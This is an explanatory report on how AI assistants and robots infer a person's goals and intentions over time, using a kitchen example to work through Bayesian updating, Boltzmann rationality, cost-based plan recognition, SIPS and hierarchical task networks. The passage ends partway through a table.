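# Recognising a Person's Goals and Intentions over Time in Human-AI Collaboration

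## What goal recognition is and why it has to run over time

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) lists the recogniser's inputs as a set of hypotheses about the goal, a model of how the environment behaves, and a sequence of observations. The problem began as an offshoot of plan recognition, an older topic in artificial intelligence. It matters in practice because robots now share workbenches with people and software assistants work on tasks alongside their users. In this report, "the person" is the human whose goal is hidden, and "the assistant" is the AI system or robot that infers the goal and may help. Research papers often call them the actor and the observer, or the actor and the helper.

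Suppose a person walks into a kitchen to make a soup, a salad or a smoothie while an assistant that could help is watching. These dishes are the candidate goals, meaning the outcomes the assistant considers possible. The person doesn't tell the assistant which one they have in mind. They start by chopping vegetables, which fits the soup and the salad about equally well and the smoothie hardly at all. Halfway through, they may find that there is no stock in the cupboard and make a salad instead, again without telling the assistant.

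### Actions, goals, plans and intentions

A goal is an outcome a person is trying to bring about, such as having hot soup on the table. A plan is a set of actions, at least partly ordered, that should lead to that outcome. Chopping a carrot is an action, and preparing the vegetables is a subtask, a part of the work that serves the larger goal. The same activity can be an action or a goal, depending on the level of description. Van-Horenbeke and Peer's review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (2021) gives the example of going to the bakery, which is an action if the goal is to get bread, but is also a goal itself, reached by leaving the house and walking there. Getting bread, in turn, is a step towards lunch. There are therefore several correct ways to describe a person's goal at any moment, and hierarchical models are meant to track all of them.

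"Intention" has a less settled meaning. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, found roboticists using it for strategies, choices of object and preferences. AI researchers borrowed most heavily from the account of the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. Even the strongest desire is not an intention in this sense, because it need not involve a commitment to act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) explains. For example, a person can want soup more than anything else in the kitchen without having decided to make it.

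Settling on a goal changes how a person thinks from then on. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He hasn't decided how to get to the airport, so he now has to work that out. His other intentions narrow the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he is meeting an old friend that afternoon. Similarly, a person may have decided to make soup but not which soup, and an assistant that tries to infer the recipe at that point is looking for a fact that does not exist yet.

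People also tend not to reconsider their intentions, though Bratman adds that intentions are "not irrevocable". Someone who comes to believe that their plan is impossible has to reconsider it. But if they arrive at the theatre and find the tickets more expensive than expected, they might reconsider or might just pay, since reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans that depend on this one. For our cook, an empty stock cupboard makes the plan impossible, while a ripe avocado on the counter is more like the expensive tickets.

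Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, disagreed with this picture. He thought an intention was more like "an interim report" on what seems best now, with no general reason to stick to it if the situation turns out differently. Other philosophers deny that rationality makes any special demand for intentions to be consistent and coherent. But much of that dispute is about what a rational person ought to do, and an assistant needs only the weaker claim that people usually carry on with what they have started. Cohen and Levesque (1990) built on Bratman's account in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, where they formalised the conditions under which a committed agent may drop a goal.

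### Watching a person and being shown

Researchers distinguish recognition problems by their inputs and outputs. Activity recognition takes noisy sensor data, such as video or accelerometer readings, and labels stretches of it with activities such as "chopping" or "walking". Goal recognition usually takes those labels as input and returns the goal that best explains them, or a probability for each candidate goal. Plan recognition returns the goal together with the past and future actions that lead to it. An assistant can set out bowls if it knows that the person is making soup, but to take over a step it also needs the plan, so that it knows which steps remain. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, object to papers that use "goal recognition" and "plan recognition" interchangeably, as several do, because identifying the plan gives you the goal but identifying the goal does not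 always give you the plan.

It also matters whether the person is trying to be understood. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, credits Cohen, Perrault and Allen with the standard terms. In keyhole recognition, the person does the task as if nobody were watching. In intended recognition, the observer can assume that the person is choosing their actions to make their intention clear. Masters and Vered also list deceptive recognition, where the person is trying to mislead. If the cook lifts the blender jug off the shelf, that is some evidence for a smoothie, though the cook may only be reaching for the pot behind it. Holding the jug up to the camera is much stronger evidence, but an assistant built for keyhole recognition would miss the difference.

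When people work together, they usually act both to get the task done and to communicate. In a kitchen, they mostly just cook and occasionally point at something. Shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot through a limited interface such as a joystick or an eye tracker, is at the communicative end. Hoffman and colleagues note that this input is normally aimed at the robot, even if it is imprecise. The assistant can also ask the person a question, but doing so interrupts them.

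### One update in the kitchen

Most recognisers that handle uncertainty keep a belief, which is a probability for each candidate goal, and revise it with Bayes' rule. The belief before a new observation is the prior. Suppose it is a cold evening and the assistant's prior is 0.5 for soup, 0.3 for salad and 0.2 for smoothie, and then the person chops vegetables.

The assistant now needs a likelihood for each goal, meaning how probable the observed behaviour would be if that were the person's goal. Say that someone making soup would start by chopping vegetables with probability 0.6, someone making salad likewise, and someone making a smoothie with probability 0.1. These numbers need not add up to one, since each belongs to a different hypothetical cook. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they do add up to one:

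P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidate goals)

| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood of chopping | Product | New belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soup | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Salad | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Smoothie | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The smoothie is now very unlikely. Soup has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, but only because soup and salad split the probability lost by the smoothie. The odds of soup against salad are still five to three, as they were before the chopping. The assistant therefore favours soup over salad only because of the prior, which reflects the cold evening. The arithmetic is simple, but finding likelihoods that describe real people is hard. One family of methods derives them from the cost of the plans that would reach each goal.

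### Why one guess is not enough

An assistant that committed to soup at this point would be wrong two times in five, even if every number in the table were right. Waiting for one more action can remove most of the doubt. If the person next fills a pot with water, and someone making soup would do that with probability 0.5 but someone with any other goal with probability 0.05, the probability of soup rises to about 94%.

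Early evidence can also point to the wrong goal. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner give an example in which an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid to E, one of six possible destinations (A to F), by a route that is not the shortest. Their method rates A, B and C most likely up to step 3, C and D after step 7, and E alone only after step 11. The agent's goal never changed, so a change in the assistant's leading guess does not by itself mean that the person has changed goals.

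A correct guess about a person's goal can go out of date even when the person has not changed their mind. The guess that the cook is "preparing the vegetables" is right for perhaps five minutes, until the vegetables are ready. An assistant that still acts on that guess will keep passing carrots when the cook wants the stock.

People also sometimes change their minds. Hoffman and colleagues warn that inferences about people "expire quickly" because people adapt to their surroundings and to the robot itself, and that a robot cannot assume a person's intents are static. Much of the technical literature has assumed they are. Masters and Vered reviewed work on model-based goal recognition (methods that reason from an explicit model of the domain) and identified 20 assumptions that researchers frequently make, often without saying so. Unless otherwise stated, the actor is assumed to have a single,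 unchanging goal, and the recogniser to receive all its observations before it begins. The cognitive scientist Chris Baker and colleagues explored changing goals as early as 2005, but by 2021 Masters and Vered saw little sign that others had followed.

Applying Bayes' rule after every action deals with ambiguity, but not with a change of goal if the model assumes that the goal is fixed. The pot of water would still count as evidence for soup long after the cook had poured it down the sink, so the model needs an additional mechanism to detect the change.

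### What the assistant needs the goal for

Even an assistant that only follows instructions needs to know the person's goal. Suppose the cook says "get the tomatoes", and there is a tin in the cupboard and fresh ones in the fridge. Either would satisfy the instruction, but the tin is right for soup and useless for salad. The assistant also needs to notice when the goal changes. If it was told to "boil some water" and follows that instruction literally, it will keep boiling the water after the cook has switched to making salad.

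Hoffman and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a worker who places car parts for a robot to weld. The robot could wait for a command, or wait until the parts are in place and react to their positions. It could also work out which stage of the assembly the team has reached and where the next part is likely to go, and have the right action ready on time. In early work that they cite, Hoffman and Breazeal proposed that anticipating a person's actions in this way makes the collaboration more fluent and the person more satisfied. Other researchers have since replicated this observation.

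Acting on a wrong guess about the person's goal is worse than waiting. If the person is making salad and the assistant tips the chopped cucumber into hot stock, the person has to start again and will probably watch the assistant more closely from then on. The assistant therefore needs to identify the most likely goal and estimate how likely it is. In the table above, the 60% probability of soup might justify moving a saucepan within reach, which does no harm if the person is making salad, but it would not justify turning on the stove.

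Roboticists infer the hidden goal in several ways, according to the same survey. Bayesian methods are easy to interpret but depend heavily on the probabilities the designer specifies. Markov models, which describe how a situation moves from one state to the next, also account for time and can link the inference directly to the robot's choice of action. Neural networks learn the mapping from behaviour to goal and tend to be more accurate than basic Markov models, but they need a lot of data about people, which is hard to collect. Most of these systems, whatever their method, choose among a few goals, positions or strategies and look only a short way ahead. Hoffman and colleagues contrast them with the belief–desire–intention systems of the 1990s, which grew out of philosophical work on intention and tried to represent long-range and conditional intents. The newer systems run on real robots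 with real sensors, but they use a much simpler notion of intention.

### From plan libraries to language models

Early recognisers, such as the one Henry Kautz and James Allen published in 1986, matched observed actions against a library of known plans. In an example from Kautz's 1991 theory, an observer sees a cook making noodles and concludes that the cook is preparing a pasta dish. The cook then makes marinara sauce, which could belong to spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. Assuming that a single dish explains both observations, the observer deduces spaghetti marinara. The method is strictly logical, and when several plans fit equally well it establishes only what they have in common. The designer must list every way of reaching every goal in advance, and, as Kautz acknowledged, the method cannot express that some plans are more likely than others to begin with. Charniak and Goldman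 (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, added these likelihoods by using a knowledge base to construct a Bayesian network, a graph of events and the probabilities linking them, and then picking out the most probable plans.

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) then replaced the library with a description of the possible actions and their effects, and used a planning program to work out the plans. This first version kept a goal only if the observations fitted an optimal plan for it, so a cook's small detour could rule out every candidate, including the true one. The 2010 version returned probabilities instead. In psychology, *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed that human observers do something similar by assuming that others plan more or less rationally and reasoning backwards from the behaviour to the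 goal. Most recently, researchers have described the situation to a large language model and asked it for the goal.

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. They gave four models standard problems from planning research, with about 14 candidate goals on average, and varied how much of the agent's plan the model could see, from 10% of the actions to all of them. They compared the models with a conventional method that counts landmarks, the actions that every plan for a given goal must include. That method's accuracy rose from 45% to 99% as more of the plan became visible. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, went from 47% to 79%, and the small open-weight GPT-OSS-20B from 67% to 97%. GPT-4o started at 44%, close to the landmark method, but seeing the whole plan raised its accuracy only to 45%.

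The language models' scores are somewhat inflated when few actions are visible. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, and with 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B named nearly five goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. The visible actions were a random sample from the whole plan, in order but with gaps, and the agent's goal never changed. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can combine evidence about one fixed goal. An assistant in the kitchen needs that ability before it can follow a cook who switches from soup to salad.

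## Scoring candidate goals against a person's actions

The chopping example used invented likelihoods. An assistant can calculate likelihoods if it knows roughly how many steps, or how much time or effort, each action takes, and assumes that people mostly avoid waste. The simplest methods treat the candidate goals as a flat list, with none nested inside another.

### From costs to likelihoods

Most of this work starts from the Boltzmann model of choice. It assumes that a person in situation s who wants goal g picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ):

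P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′, g)) over all available actions a′)

An action's Q is the negative cost of the lowest-cost route to the goal that begins with that action, so actions that start lower-cost routes have a higher Q. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person prefers those actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the action with the highest Q. Researchers still routinely use the formula, for example in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025).

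Suppose the vegetables are ready and the cook can take the pot, the salad bowl or the blender. Taking the wrong one adds two steps, one to pick it up and one to put it back. If the shortest way to finish the soup takes five steps starting with the pot, it takes seven starting with the bowl or the blender. At β = 1, a cook making soup therefore takes the pot with probability 0.79, and a cook making either of the other dishes takes it with probability 0.11. Seeing the cook take the pot raises the belief in soup from 0.60, its value after the chopping, to 0.92. At β = 0.2, these probabilities are 0.43 and 0.29, and the belief in soup rises only to 0.69.

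Only the differences between options affect the score. Soup takes longer to make than salad, but every option for a cook making soup includes the extra steps, so they cancel when the formula divides by the sum over options. If people make quick dishes more often, the prior should reflect that.

The exponential form is a modelling choice, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives some reasons for it. Varying β takes the model smoothly from random to optimal choice. The form also gives the distribution with maximum entropy (roughly, the fewest added assumptions) that matches certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour. Alternatives include the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which a person picks the option that looks best after random errors have distorted how good each one looks.

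### Comparing two plans for each goal

To use the Boltzmann formula directly, the assistant has to know Q for every action in every situation, and it has to see each action the person takes. Ramírez and Geffner avoided both requirements by scoring the whole observed sequence at once. For each candidate goal G, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O in the right order, and the cheapest plan that does not. Δ(G) is the cost with the observations minus the cost without them, and the likelihood is

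P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × Δ(G)))

In this example, the cook has filled a pot with water. Soup (goal A) takes 10 steps with the pot and 12 without it, because the cook would otherwise have to heat the soup in batches in the microwave. Salad (goal B) normally takes 10 steps, or 14 if the cook fills a pot and then has to empty it, dry it and put it away. Soup and salad have equal priors, and the smoothie is left out.

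| Goal | Cheapest plan that fits | Cheapest plan that does not | Δ | Likelihood, β = 1 | Likelihood, β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (soup) | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| B (salad) | 14 | 10 | +4 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

At β = 1, the belief that the person's goal is soup is 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.02), or 0.98. At β = 0.2, it is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.31), or about 0.66.

A simpler method compares the optimal plan that fits the person's actions with the optimal plan overall, for each goal. Masters and Sardina (2019) showed in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that, for navigation problems, this ranks the goals the same way as Ramírez and Geffner's comparison and takes less than half the computing time. The one exception is when the observed actions lie on an optimal route to several goals, but on the only optimal route to one of them. For example, a cook might be able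 to make soup equally easily from frozen or fresh vegetables, but salad only from fresh ones. Chopping fresh vegetables then fits an optimal plan for either dish, so the simpler method scores them equally. Ramírez and Geffner's comparison still favours salad, because salad requires chopping and soup does not.

The planning program does not need to be modified. Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the problem that becomes true only once the observed actions have happened in order. For each candidate goal, they then ask for one plan that ends with this fact true and one that ends with it false, so twenty goals require solving forty planning problems.

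Ramírez and Geffner's method scores a goal by its most efficient plans and ignores how many plans there are. If only one of four equally efficient ways to make soup begins with frying an onion, frying an onion should be a third as likely as not frying one, but the formula treats the two as equally likely. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and argue that the approximation is reasonable when efficient plans are much more probable than inefficient ones.

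One of their six test domains was a kitchen. The recogniser was given only which objects a person took and which appliances they used, and it had to choose between breakfast, lunch and dinner. The true meal was among the top-rated goals in 88% of problems when 10% of these actions were visible, and in all problems when at least half were. But even when every such action was visible, an average of nearly 1.5 of the three meals had the top rating because of ties.

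The choice of planner affected both speed and accuracy. With all actions visible in the kitchen problems, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan took 488 seconds per problem. One that stops at the first plan it finds took less than a second and still ranked the true meal first every time. In Block Words, where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, the faster planner never ranked the true word first when 10% of the actions were visible. The optimal planner always did, usually in a tie with several other words. An error in either plan's cost changes Δ and therefore the likelihoods.

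### Choosing β

In the pot example, the cook does the same thing at both values of β, and soup is the more likely goal each time, but confidence in soup falls from 98% at β = 1 to 66% at β = 0.2. An assistant that turns on the stove at 90% confidence would act at β = 1 and wait at β = 0.2, purely because of its designer's assumption about how efficient cooks are. If the priors are unequal, β can even change which goal is more likely. With a prior of 0.8 for salad, the probability of soup is 92% at β = 1 and 33% at β = 0.2.

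Many designers leave β at 1. Ramírez did so in his thesis and code, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual models of people's preferences between AI outputs implicitly use the same value. But 1 has no special meaning, because β multiplies a cost and its effect depends on the cost's units. Measuring costs in seconds instead of minutes has the same effect as making β sixty times larger.

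It is safer to guess β too low than too high. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies the related problem of reward learning, where a robot infers what a person values from their choices. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains a best explanation of their choices at any β, so a low value only makes the robot less confident. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. Simulations in small grid worlds showed the same asymmetry. A kitchen assistant that guesses too low will wait longer and ask more questions, which is safer than acting on the wrong dish because it guessed too high.

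An assistant can also fit β to data if it sees some behaviour whose goal it already knows. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people, who were told the rewards before giving feedback about them. When people demonstrated a route using deliberately slippery controls, the fitted β led to better inferences than β = 1. Fitting β made little difference when people only had to say which of two routes was better, because they nearly always chose correctly. In the kitchen, the assistant could watch the cook make a few dishes announced beforehand.

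Fitting a single value still assumes that the person is equally efficient throughout. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that because of this assumption, Ramírez and Geffner's formula oddly raises the probability of the leading goal when behaviour becomes more wasteful by the same amount for every goal. In their example, an agent sets off towards one of three destinations and then walks in circles. With β = 0.1, the probability of that destination rises from 42% to 48% after nine loops.

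They correct this by lowering β as the waste accumulates. For each goal, they divide the cost of the cheapest plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes what the agent has already done. They set β to the highest of these ratios, raised to a power that controls how fast confidence should fall. They also replace the likelihood with exp(−βΔ), because the 1 in the original denominator causes the anomaly. The probability of the agent's apparent destination now starts at 98%, drops to 58% after one loop and reaches 34% after nine, which is close to chance among three goals.

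If a cook preheated the oven, which none of the three dishes needs, every ratio would fall. The ratios would fall in the same way if the cook had switched from soup to salad or was baking bread, which isn't on the list. The adjusted formula rightly makes the assistant less confident in all these cases, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

Another option is to treat β as unknown. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) allows for a prior over β, so the assistant can update its beliefs about the goal and the person's efficiency together. In the pot example, giving equal weight to β = 1 and β = 0.2 gives soup a probability of 82%. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β from one observation to the next, so that less reliable choices count for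 less.

### When the person plans badly

No value of β properly describes a person who plans badly. Boltzmann noise represents occasional slips by a cook whose choices otherwise reflect how good each option really is. But a cook who hasn't thought ahead can take a series of steps that each look sensible and still reach a dead end.

Suppose a cook has just enough stock for a soup and uses half of it to soften the onions. Soup is now impossible, so the cost of reaching it is infinite, and the Boltzmann model gives a cook who wants soup zero probability of doing this. For a cook making salad, softening onions in stock is a pointless detour, which is unlikely but possible. The model therefore rules out soup, even though anyone watching would conclude that the cook wants soup.

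Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people a maze in which an agent wanted a red gem behind two locked doors. The agent used up a key on the first door instead of collecting the other two keys it would need. As soon as the door opened, the observers identified the red gem as the goal, though they knew the agent could no longer reach it. At that point, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without a key.

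Plans that involve backtracking cause a milder version of the same problem. If the cook puts the pot on the stove and then walks back to the cupboard for the stock, the model treats the return trip as noise that could happen under any goal. A human observer would see that the cook had forgotten something. Efficient behaviour can also be harder to interpret than inefficient behaviour. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* discusses experiments in which people often recognised the goal of a far-from-optimal movement quickly and took longer over optimal ones.

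*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which assuming Boltzmann noise led to much worse inferences when the person was irrational in some other way, such as being short-sighted. Knowing the type of irrationality was often enough to make the inferences much better, even when the estimate of its severity was wrong.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a goal recogniser that models one type of irrationality, limited planning. Their method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), assumes that the person looks a limited distance ahead, carries out the partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The number of situations the person considers before they stop searching is random, with very short and very long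 searches unlikely. The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm that explores the options with the lowest estimated total cost first. The simulated person follows each plan exactly, so the randomness in their behaviour comes from planning.

An exact calculation of the belief would have to add up every plan that the person might have formed. SIPS approximates it by particle filtering. A particle is one complete guess about what the person has in mind, in this case a goal and a partial plan. Its weight reflects how well that guess has matched the observations. The procedure is:

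1. Draw a set of particles, with goals in proportion to the prior and no plans yet.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether each particle's plan already covers this moment. If it doesn't, run the limited search to extend the plan.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation under that particle, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one. The belief in soup is the total weight of the particles whose goal is soup.
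4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample by copying the heavy particles and dropping the light ones.

SIPS extends its plans only when new actions arrive, so it never has to solve the whole task for every goal in advance. It can also account for the wasted stock. Some of the soup particles will have stopped searching early, with a plan that softens the onions in stock but ends before the stock runs out. When the cook softens the onions this way, those particles gain weight, and the estimated probability that the goal is soup rises even though the cook can no longer make it.

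Resampling can remove a goal from the set if all its particles have low weights, and later evidence for that goal then has no effect. SIPS can guard against this by proposing new goals that look close to the current situation, or a new plan from around the point where a particle's predictions went wrong. It accepts or rejects each proposal by a rule that keeps the approximation sound. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that they could do without this step in their main tests, which used ten particles per goal.

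Those tests covered four domains. In Taxi, a taxi takes a passenger to one of three places. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent looks for one of three gems in a maze where each key works only once. Block Words has five candidate words, and Intrusion Detection has 20 candidate sets of attacks on computer servers. The baseline was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes each goal's Boltzmann action probabilities in advance by sampling possible situations. An "oracle" version of the baseline received the test paths beforehand, which no real assistant could have. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when three quarters of the path was visible, and the average computing time per step.

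| Domain | SIPS | Baseline | Oracle baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7 s) |
| Block Words | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6 s) |

In the maze and server domains, the ordinary baseline did no better than guessing because its calculation had not converged. These 2020 figures are therefore mostly evidence of how much computation it takes to plan everything in advance. The oracle baseline, which largely avoids that computation, beat SIPS in all four domains at this stage. But SIPS was ahead in three of the four when only a quarter of the path was visible, which matters because a useful assistant needs to recognise the goal early.

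The inefficient paths in these tests also came from SIPS's own model of how people plan, which gave it an advantage. On paths from five real people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in Block Words, again three quarters of the way through. A small comparison with human observers gives better evidence for SIPS's account of human psychology. Eight people watched ten paths through the maze, six of them with detours or failures, and their judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's and at only 0.51 with the oracle baseline's.

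### Other mistakes, and habits

People also make mistakes unrelated to how far ahead they plan. Alanqary and colleagues extended SIPS to model two kinds. At each step, the person has a small chance of taking an unintended action, such as dropping a block, and a chance of temporarily confusing the goal with a similar one. In Block Words, an agent trying to spell "pear" might first stack "paer". The Boltzmann model then favours "reap", which takes fewer steps to reach from there, while human observers and the extended model still favour "pear".

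Across 16 paths in each domain, the extended model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words. However, models with only action noise did slightly better on maze paths that contained only slips. In Block Words, even the Boltzmann model did well on planning mistakes, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two actions. Action noise seems to explain short errors adequately, and the extended model is worth the extra computation when a mistake is long or irreversible.

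A value of β fitted to a person's actions in one task, such as making soup, may be badly wrong when they do another, such as assembling a shelf. In the same experiments, the Boltzmann model matched the observers best with β = 0.125 in the maze, the lowest value the researchers tried, and with β = 2 in Block Words. Every action cost 1 in both domains, so different cost units do not explain this sixteenfold difference.

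Researchers have since taken limited planning into robotics. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) models it both in the order of a person's subtasks and in the path of their movements. Another approach is to learn what people actually do instead of assuming that they are efficient. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate policy, a rule for choosing actions, to imitate demonstrations of each goal. The recogniser then picks the goal whose policy best predicts the new behaviour. In the paper's example, a person always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north, though an eastern route is just as short. If this person sets off east, they are probably going to work, but a recogniser that uses only distance can't infer that.

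In a simulated version of this example, GRAIL identified the destination perfectly with 20–40% of the path visible. A baseline recogniser, trained by reinforcement learning to expect optimal behaviour, did about as well as chance. With six destinations, 30% of the path visible and an agent that made needless turns, the simplest version of GRAIL reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.84, against 0.57 for the baseline. When the agent took the shortest path, the baseline scored higher, at 0.87 against 0.79. The researchers programmed the habits and needless turns themselves, so these results don't show how well GRAIL would learn a real cook's habits. GRAIL also needs several demonstrations of every goal, which it wouldn't have for someone using a kitchen for the first time.

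Both SIPS and GRAIL choose from a finite list of final goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described this as a limitation of their method, because human goals serve other goals. A cook who is softening onions is also making the base of a soup and getting dinner ready, but an assistant choosing from a flat list treats these goals as mutually exclusive.

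## Describing goals as a hierarchy and inferring every level

Preparing vegetables is part of making both soup and salad, so the assistant should calculate the probability of this goal by adding the probabilities of every explanation that includes it. After the chopping in the first example, soup had a probability of 0.60 and salad 0.36. The assistant can therefore be 96% sure that the cook is preparing vegetables for a dish, but only 60% sure that the dish is soup.

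That partial answer comes earlier than the full one, and it is often sufficient for the assistant to help, for example by washing the next carrot. A hierarchy can also represent a subtask ending while the larger goal continues. An assistant with a flat list of goals might mistake the end of the chopping for a change of goal.

### Writing soup as a hierarchical task network

A hierarchical task network (HTN) describes work as tasks that break down into smaller tasks. Making soup is a compound task, because nobody can do it in one movement. Chopping is a primitive task, or action. A method is one way of breaking down a compound task, and it lists the subtasks and any constraints on their order. A compound task can have several methods, and a planning program keeps applying methods until only actions remain. Here is a small network for the kitchen:

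| Compound task | Method | Subtasks | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make soup | Stock from a carton | Prepare vegetables, heat stock, add vegetables to pot | Add vegetables last |
| Make soup | Home-made stock | Prepare vegetables, fill pot, boil bones, strain stock, add vegetables to pot | Fill, boil, strain in that order; add vegetables last |
| Make salad | Only one | Prepare vegetables, make dressing, toss | Toss last |
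| Prepare vegetables | Only one | Wash, chop | As listed |
| Heat stock | Only one | Pour stock, turn on stove | As listed |

If the table sets no order between two subtasks, the cook can alternate between them, for example by pouring the stock after washing the vegetables and before chopping them. Making soup from a carton takes five actions, which the cook can do in six different orders.

Each action also has preconditions and effects, as in ordinary planning. Pouring stock requires a carton with stock in it. If the carton is empty, the first method for soup is impossible but the second may still work, so a cook who then gets out bones has changed method but not goal. A recogniser that knows only one way to make soup would miss this.

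A task network is a triple (T, ≺, α), where T is a set of task occurrences, ≺ is a partial order on which occurrences must come before others, and α maps each occurrence to a task name. Two occurrences can have the same name, so a network can include chopping an onion twice. A method pairs a compound task with a task network. Applying the method replaces the task with that network, and the new subtasks take the old task's place in the order.

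### Plan libraries, temporal logic and trees

HTN recognisers grew out of an older tradition of hierarchical plan libraries, which began with Kautz and Allen. Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman gave the library a form close to a grammar, which *SLIM* (2017) sets out. The library contains actions, complex tasks, some of which can be goals, and rules for breaking tasks down, each with ordering constraints and a probability. Geib and Goldman's recogniser, PHATT, first builds a partial tree connecting the first observed action to a possible goal. It then tries to attach each new action to each existing explanation, either as the next step of a plan already under way or as the start of a new one.

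*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first published in 1999) explains the model of behaviour behind this approach. A person chooses one or more goals and a method for each. At any moment, some actions are pending, meaning that the steps before them are finished. The person does one of the pending actions, which may make others pending. The model therefore allows for a cook who makes soup and salad at once, switching between them.

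This model can also use actions the person has not taken as evidence. Suppose a cook who wants soup reaches for the pot with probability 1/3 at each step until they have it, and everything else they do is equally likely under any goal. After four steps without the pot, the likelihood of soup has fallen to (2/3)⁴, or about 0.20, and the belief in soup drops from 0.60 to 0.23. In an example from Goldman and colleagues, a space station operator opens a panel and starts a generator, either for more power or for more oxygen. The longer the operator goes without starting the oxygen generator, the more likely they wanted power.

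The same paper covers two complications for an assistant. People do some actions for their own sake, as when a plant operator glances at the temperature while nothing else is happening, so a recogniser shouldn't assume a larger goal behind every action. The assistant's own actions also change the scene. If the assistant fills the pot, the model has to treat that step as an intervention, because the full pot is no evidence of what the cook wants.

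In the space station, the operator may also have opened the panel for both reasons. A tree that gives each task a single parent can't represent this. Such a tree also needs two copies of "prepare vegetables", one under soup and one under salad, and can't show one pile of chopped carrots going into both. An assistant that keeps a tree of the person's intentions and revises it over time has the same problem if every node has one parent. A directed acyclic graph avoids the problem because a task can have several parents. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a 2017 survey, traces this kind of plan library to work by Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka in 2005. Graphs also suit office work, where one spreadsheet may serve several projects.

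Some goals have no last step, such as a cook's goal of keeping the worktop clean all evening or making sure that the stove never stays on unattended. Temporal logic can express these goals because it adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2023), in *Temporal Logic-Based Intent Monitoring for Mobile Robots*, use it to infer two levels of intent. The lower level predicts which place a person is walking to next. The upper level tracks the probability of each of several long-running missions, such as going back and forth between a work station and an oven. A program translates each mission's formula into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted moves. The recogniser then applies the Boltzmann model, so moves are more probable if they lead to ways of completing the mission that take less effort.

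Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested the method on recordings of people walking around a room with six marked areas. Most were visitors who wandered between four of the areas. A laboratory worker went round three areas in a fixed order, and a utility worker moved between two. The recogniser had a correct formula for each role and up to ten random ones, and the correct formula was the most probable for all three roles. The result was least certain for the visitors, whose routes were less efficient. The recogniser also had a default formula that permits any behaviour. When the only other formula was wrong, the default received most of the probability, and the method still predicted the next area as well as before.

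All four representations depend on someone who knows the domain:

| Representation | What the author has to write |
| --- | --- |
| Plan library | Every rule for breaking down every goal, with its ordering constraints and probability |
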